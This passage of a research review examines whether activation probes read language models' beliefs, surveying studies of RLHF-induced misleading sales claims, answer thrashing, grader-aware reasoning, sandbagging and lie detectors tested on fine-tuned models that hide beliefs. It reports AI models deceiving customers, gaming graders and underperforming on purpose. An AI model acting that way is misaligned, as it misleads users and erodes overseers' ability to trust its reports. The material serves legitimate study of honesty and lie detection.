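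The low score could mean that the model no longer treated the fact as false, or that it still did but fine-tuning had changed the activations so that the readout missed this. The score of 0.324 makes it unlikely that the readout failed completely, although the original model scored higher, at 0.534. The researchers also trained models to accept facts that appear inside a special tag in the prompt. They fitted a new readout to each of these models, and false and true facts still differed by at most 0.004.

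*Layer of Truth* (2025) finds that further pretraining on plausible falsehoods can overwrite a model's internal preference for the true answer, often abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. It defines a belief as a learned preference between competing answers and measures that preference with the logit lens. The result is therefore closer to a change in text likelihood at each layer than to a change in a truth direction.

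*Honesty Is a Race* showed, using an unchanged probe, that a model can still represent the truth internally after reinforcement learning, even when its answers no longer reflect it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Nabi, in which a common reinforcement learning method rotated the truth direction but didn't reduce the accuracy of a newly fitted probe.

These studies use different models and measures, so they don't establish which kind of training leads to which outcome. One plausible explanation for the different outcomes is that a model can learn to give a false answer by changing only how it answers, but to predict thousands of documents that assume the falsehood, it has to use the falsehood in many contexts.

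### When claims stop following beliefs

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. *The Polite Liar* argues that training on human preferences produces this indifference. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may say that a package should arrive within three to five business days, because raters prefer a complete answer.

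In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure indifference to truth. Their main experiment simulates a shop where an AI assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants a particular feature but can see only the prices. The assistant's prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that it doesn't, or gives no information about it. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

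| Information in the assistant's prompt | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one case, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button, and the prompt didn't specify whether the cheapest of the three microwaves had one. Before RLHF, the model told the customer that this was unclear. After RLHF, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

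The association between the information in the prompt and the model's claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The claims still carried some information, since the model made fewer positive claims about products that lacked the feature than about those that had it.

Liang and colleagues also compared the claims with what they call the model's internal belief. Let p be the probability the model gives to a statement being true, and let q be the share of statements that it claims are true. Their Bullshit Index is:

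r = (average p when the model claims "true" − average p when it claims "false") / (standard deviation of p) × √(q(1 − q))

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Suppose a model gives five statements a p of 0.9 and five others a p of 0.1. If it claims that only the first five are true, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the opposite, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because claims that consistently contradict the model's beliefs still depend on them. If training leaves those beliefs unchanged but leads the model to claim that nine of the ten statements are true, including four with a p of 0.1, r falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to about 0.67.

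After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues attribute this more to the model no longer being committed to reporting the truth than to confusion about what is true.

However, Liang and colleagues measure belief by an output probability. They asked the model whether it believed the product had the feature, with 1 for yes and 2 for no, and recorded the probability of the first token. RLHF could have changed this answer too. The question also had no "not specified" option, although many prompts left the feature out. They acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

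The comparison shows that the model's claims to customers changed in a way that its answers to a direct question did not, which is evidence against the idea that RLHF simply convinced the model that every product has every feature. The comparison doesn't show whether the model represented its sales claims as false while making them. A truth probe on the activations during those claims could help to distinguish lying from indifference. False claims should score low if the model was lying, but if it was indifferent, it might not have computed whether they were true, and their scores might be uninformative.

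The index can also be high for reasons other than indifference. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a separate set of scenarios that all involve a known drawback, such as a fund with high risks. A model that read each prompt correctly would give every drawback a high p. Because p would then vary little, its correlation with the model's claims could be near zero even if the model usually mentioned the drawbacks.

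RLHF also made true but misleading statements more common and more harmful. Their estimated harm to the customer rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, the largest of the four kinds of bullshit it measured. In one example, a customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a special filter. The model recommended one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", but didn't say that the information it had didn't mention the filter. A truth probe that scored each sentence separately might not flag any of this advice as false, whether the probe reads belief, probable text or rewarded output.

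### Working out one answer and giving another

Training can also reward a false answer by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps switching between two answers while it reasons. In the card's main example, the model correctly derives 24 as the area of a triangle but keeps writing 48. It writes that it is doing this by accident and suggests that a demon has possessed it. It then derives 24 again but gives 48 as its final answer.

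Anthropic often saw this on problems where the label used to assign rewards was wrong. On the triangle problem, training had rewarded the model more for answering 48 than for answering 24. The company didn't see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

Two methods supported the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The first was an attribution graph, which traces how features (patterns of activity that researchers can interpret) contribute to an output. The graph traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem, before it had worked anything out. The second was an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. It generated "the standard answer is 48" from the activations at one token of the problem.

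A "say 48" feature sounds like a reflex, while "the standard answer is 48" sounds more like a belief about this problem that conflicts with the calculation. The evidence doesn't settle which description is better, and the oracle's description could be wrong because the oracle is also a language model. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 about answer thrashing, Claude's answer described a conflict between what a model computes and what it is compelled to do. That is a good summary of the transcript but weak evidence about the mechanism, because the model's comments about itself are outputs too.

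Researchers could fit a truth probe on other maths problems with correct labels and track its scores as the model switches between 24 and 48. After the model derives 24, a probe that reads the model's current belief should score 24 above 48, while one that reads reward should score 48 higher. A high score for 48 would not show whether the probe reads reward or likelihood, because training also made 48 a probable completion.

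The same card describes a false statement that nobody rewarded directly. The model called a tool that should have returned 491 but returned 492 because of an error, and then reported the tool's output as 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic checked whether the model had meant to mislead the user. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already computed 491 while processing the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's output.

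The deception features became active after the model wrote 491, and the oracle then described the answer as deceptive. The model therefore seems to have registered the discrepancy only after making the false report. A detector that reads activations at the end of a statement could classify this as a lie, although the attribution graph shows no sign of an intention to deceive. The example is also difficult for a truth probe because 491 is the correct answer to the maths problem but not what the tool returned.

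### Reasoning about how graders will score an answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains direct evidence that a model can represent something like what training rewards. In one training task, an early version of the model had to add posts to a business's social media tool. The task didn't mention grading, but the model's written reasoning included a question about what "the grader" would check and a list of likely criteria. In another task, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model's reasoning turned to whether the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and the model didn't ask the user about the problem.

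Anthropic considers this concerning because it implies that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic found no clear examples of such reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

A model can also reason about graders without mentioning them in its text. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, recorded activations at 50 random tokens in each, and used another model to translate the activations into short descriptions. In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text did. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

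These findings make the reward reading more plausible than artificial games alone would, such as the one used to find the value axis, because they come from ordinary training tasks. A probe fitted on a model's own answers could pick up the same information. But a model can represent what a grader checks without representing the answer as true. The model listed criteria such as whether a post contained a hashtag, and it could do so while separately representing whether the task was finished.

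### Models that may not be lying

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to hide something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that many of these models may not be lying. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false when making it. If the model has come to believe the statement or has learned to say it by reflex, a detector that finds no lie is right, but the test counts that result as an error.

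Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, some models imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. These models may have learned to produce weak answers without working out the good ones. Taylor and colleagues, who built one such family, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", that is, as underperforming on purpose.

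Asking these models whether they have hidden behaviours is unreliable, because they may admit to ones they don't have. Researchers built many of them on Llama 3.3 70B, and even the ordinary version falsely admitted to hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

Other labels are unreliable because the answer key is wrong. One dataset labels a model's answer a lie if the model answers a question about hazardous science correctly in harmless phrasings but incorrectly in a harmful one. When Cooney and colleagues had another model answer the questions, its answer differed from the official one for 34% of the answers labeled lies and 13% of those labeled honest, so some of the labeled lies may have been correct.

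### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some assume the user is a particular gender, female or male, but deny having any information about it. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety, praise themselves over rival models, or do badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

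To create each model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected the base model's responses and had another model make small corrections. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned only on examples where the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. When asked about the user's gender, one of these models writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies knowing it in its answer.

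Training on such reasoning could teach a model to write about a belief that it doesn't otherwise use, so the researchers tested the models on tasks that required the belief indirectly. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. Qwen 3.5 used the gender it had learned in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. These results are evidence against the models merely repeating a trained response, although the belief doesn't shape every answer.

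Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes like those in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, one trained on facts that follow a request to be honest or dishonest and one based on the question "Did you lie?" For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and used only the output probabilities of "yes" and "no". For comparison, they also ran the detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia.

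They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest requests | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
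| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged about 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that caught 5% of the lies and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it usually ranked lies above honest answers. The first probe, with an AUROC of 0.75, still separated lies from honest answers moderately well. But a better threshold wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the AUROCs were lower too.

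When the researchers used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender, the first probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance. These detectors apparently don't work on this kind of lie, even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably explains its drop on the trained models.

The statements also differ from those used to train most truth probes. "I don't have any information about your gender" is about the model itself, so a probe that reads stored facts about cities or chemistry might have nothing relevant to read. The results therefore count more against using current probes as general lie detectors than against the view that truth probes read a model's beliefs about plain facts.

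### Verifying a hidden belief

To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes something else. Doing that is itself lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that some method has already detected. The lies that are hardest to detect are left out because nobody can label them.

In this study, a fourth detector, a separate language model that read both the model's written reasoning and its answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to having kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief. The score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on models whose reasoning doesn't mention what they are hiding, which are the models where a probe would be most useful.

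The selection may have made the lies easier for the other detectors to catch too, so the scores of 0.50 to 0.65 could be too high. Wrong labels would have the opposite effect, because a good detector would score worse if the model didn't hold the belief attributed to it on some questions. The fine-tuning examples came from prompted models, so lies that arise in ordinary training could look different inside the model. The study also didn't train models to evade the detectors, and such training could make lies harder to catch.

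Cooney and colleagues discuss other ways to verify a model's belief, but each has a weakness. Researchers can check whether the model expresses the belief in a harmless context, though it may not hold the same belief while lying. They can write the start of the model's answer, but if that text contains part of the answer, it might create the belief they are looking for. They can also assume that a model keeps widely known facts from pretraining, which is reasonable for the colour of the sky but doesn't help with a hidden goal.

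A test of whether truth probes read beliefs is circular if it uses a truth probe to verify what the model believes. *Knowingly Wrong* has this problem because it treats a probe's score as a measure of the belief that survives training. The best support for this interpretation is that the score also predicted misalignment, which the researchers measured separately from the probe.
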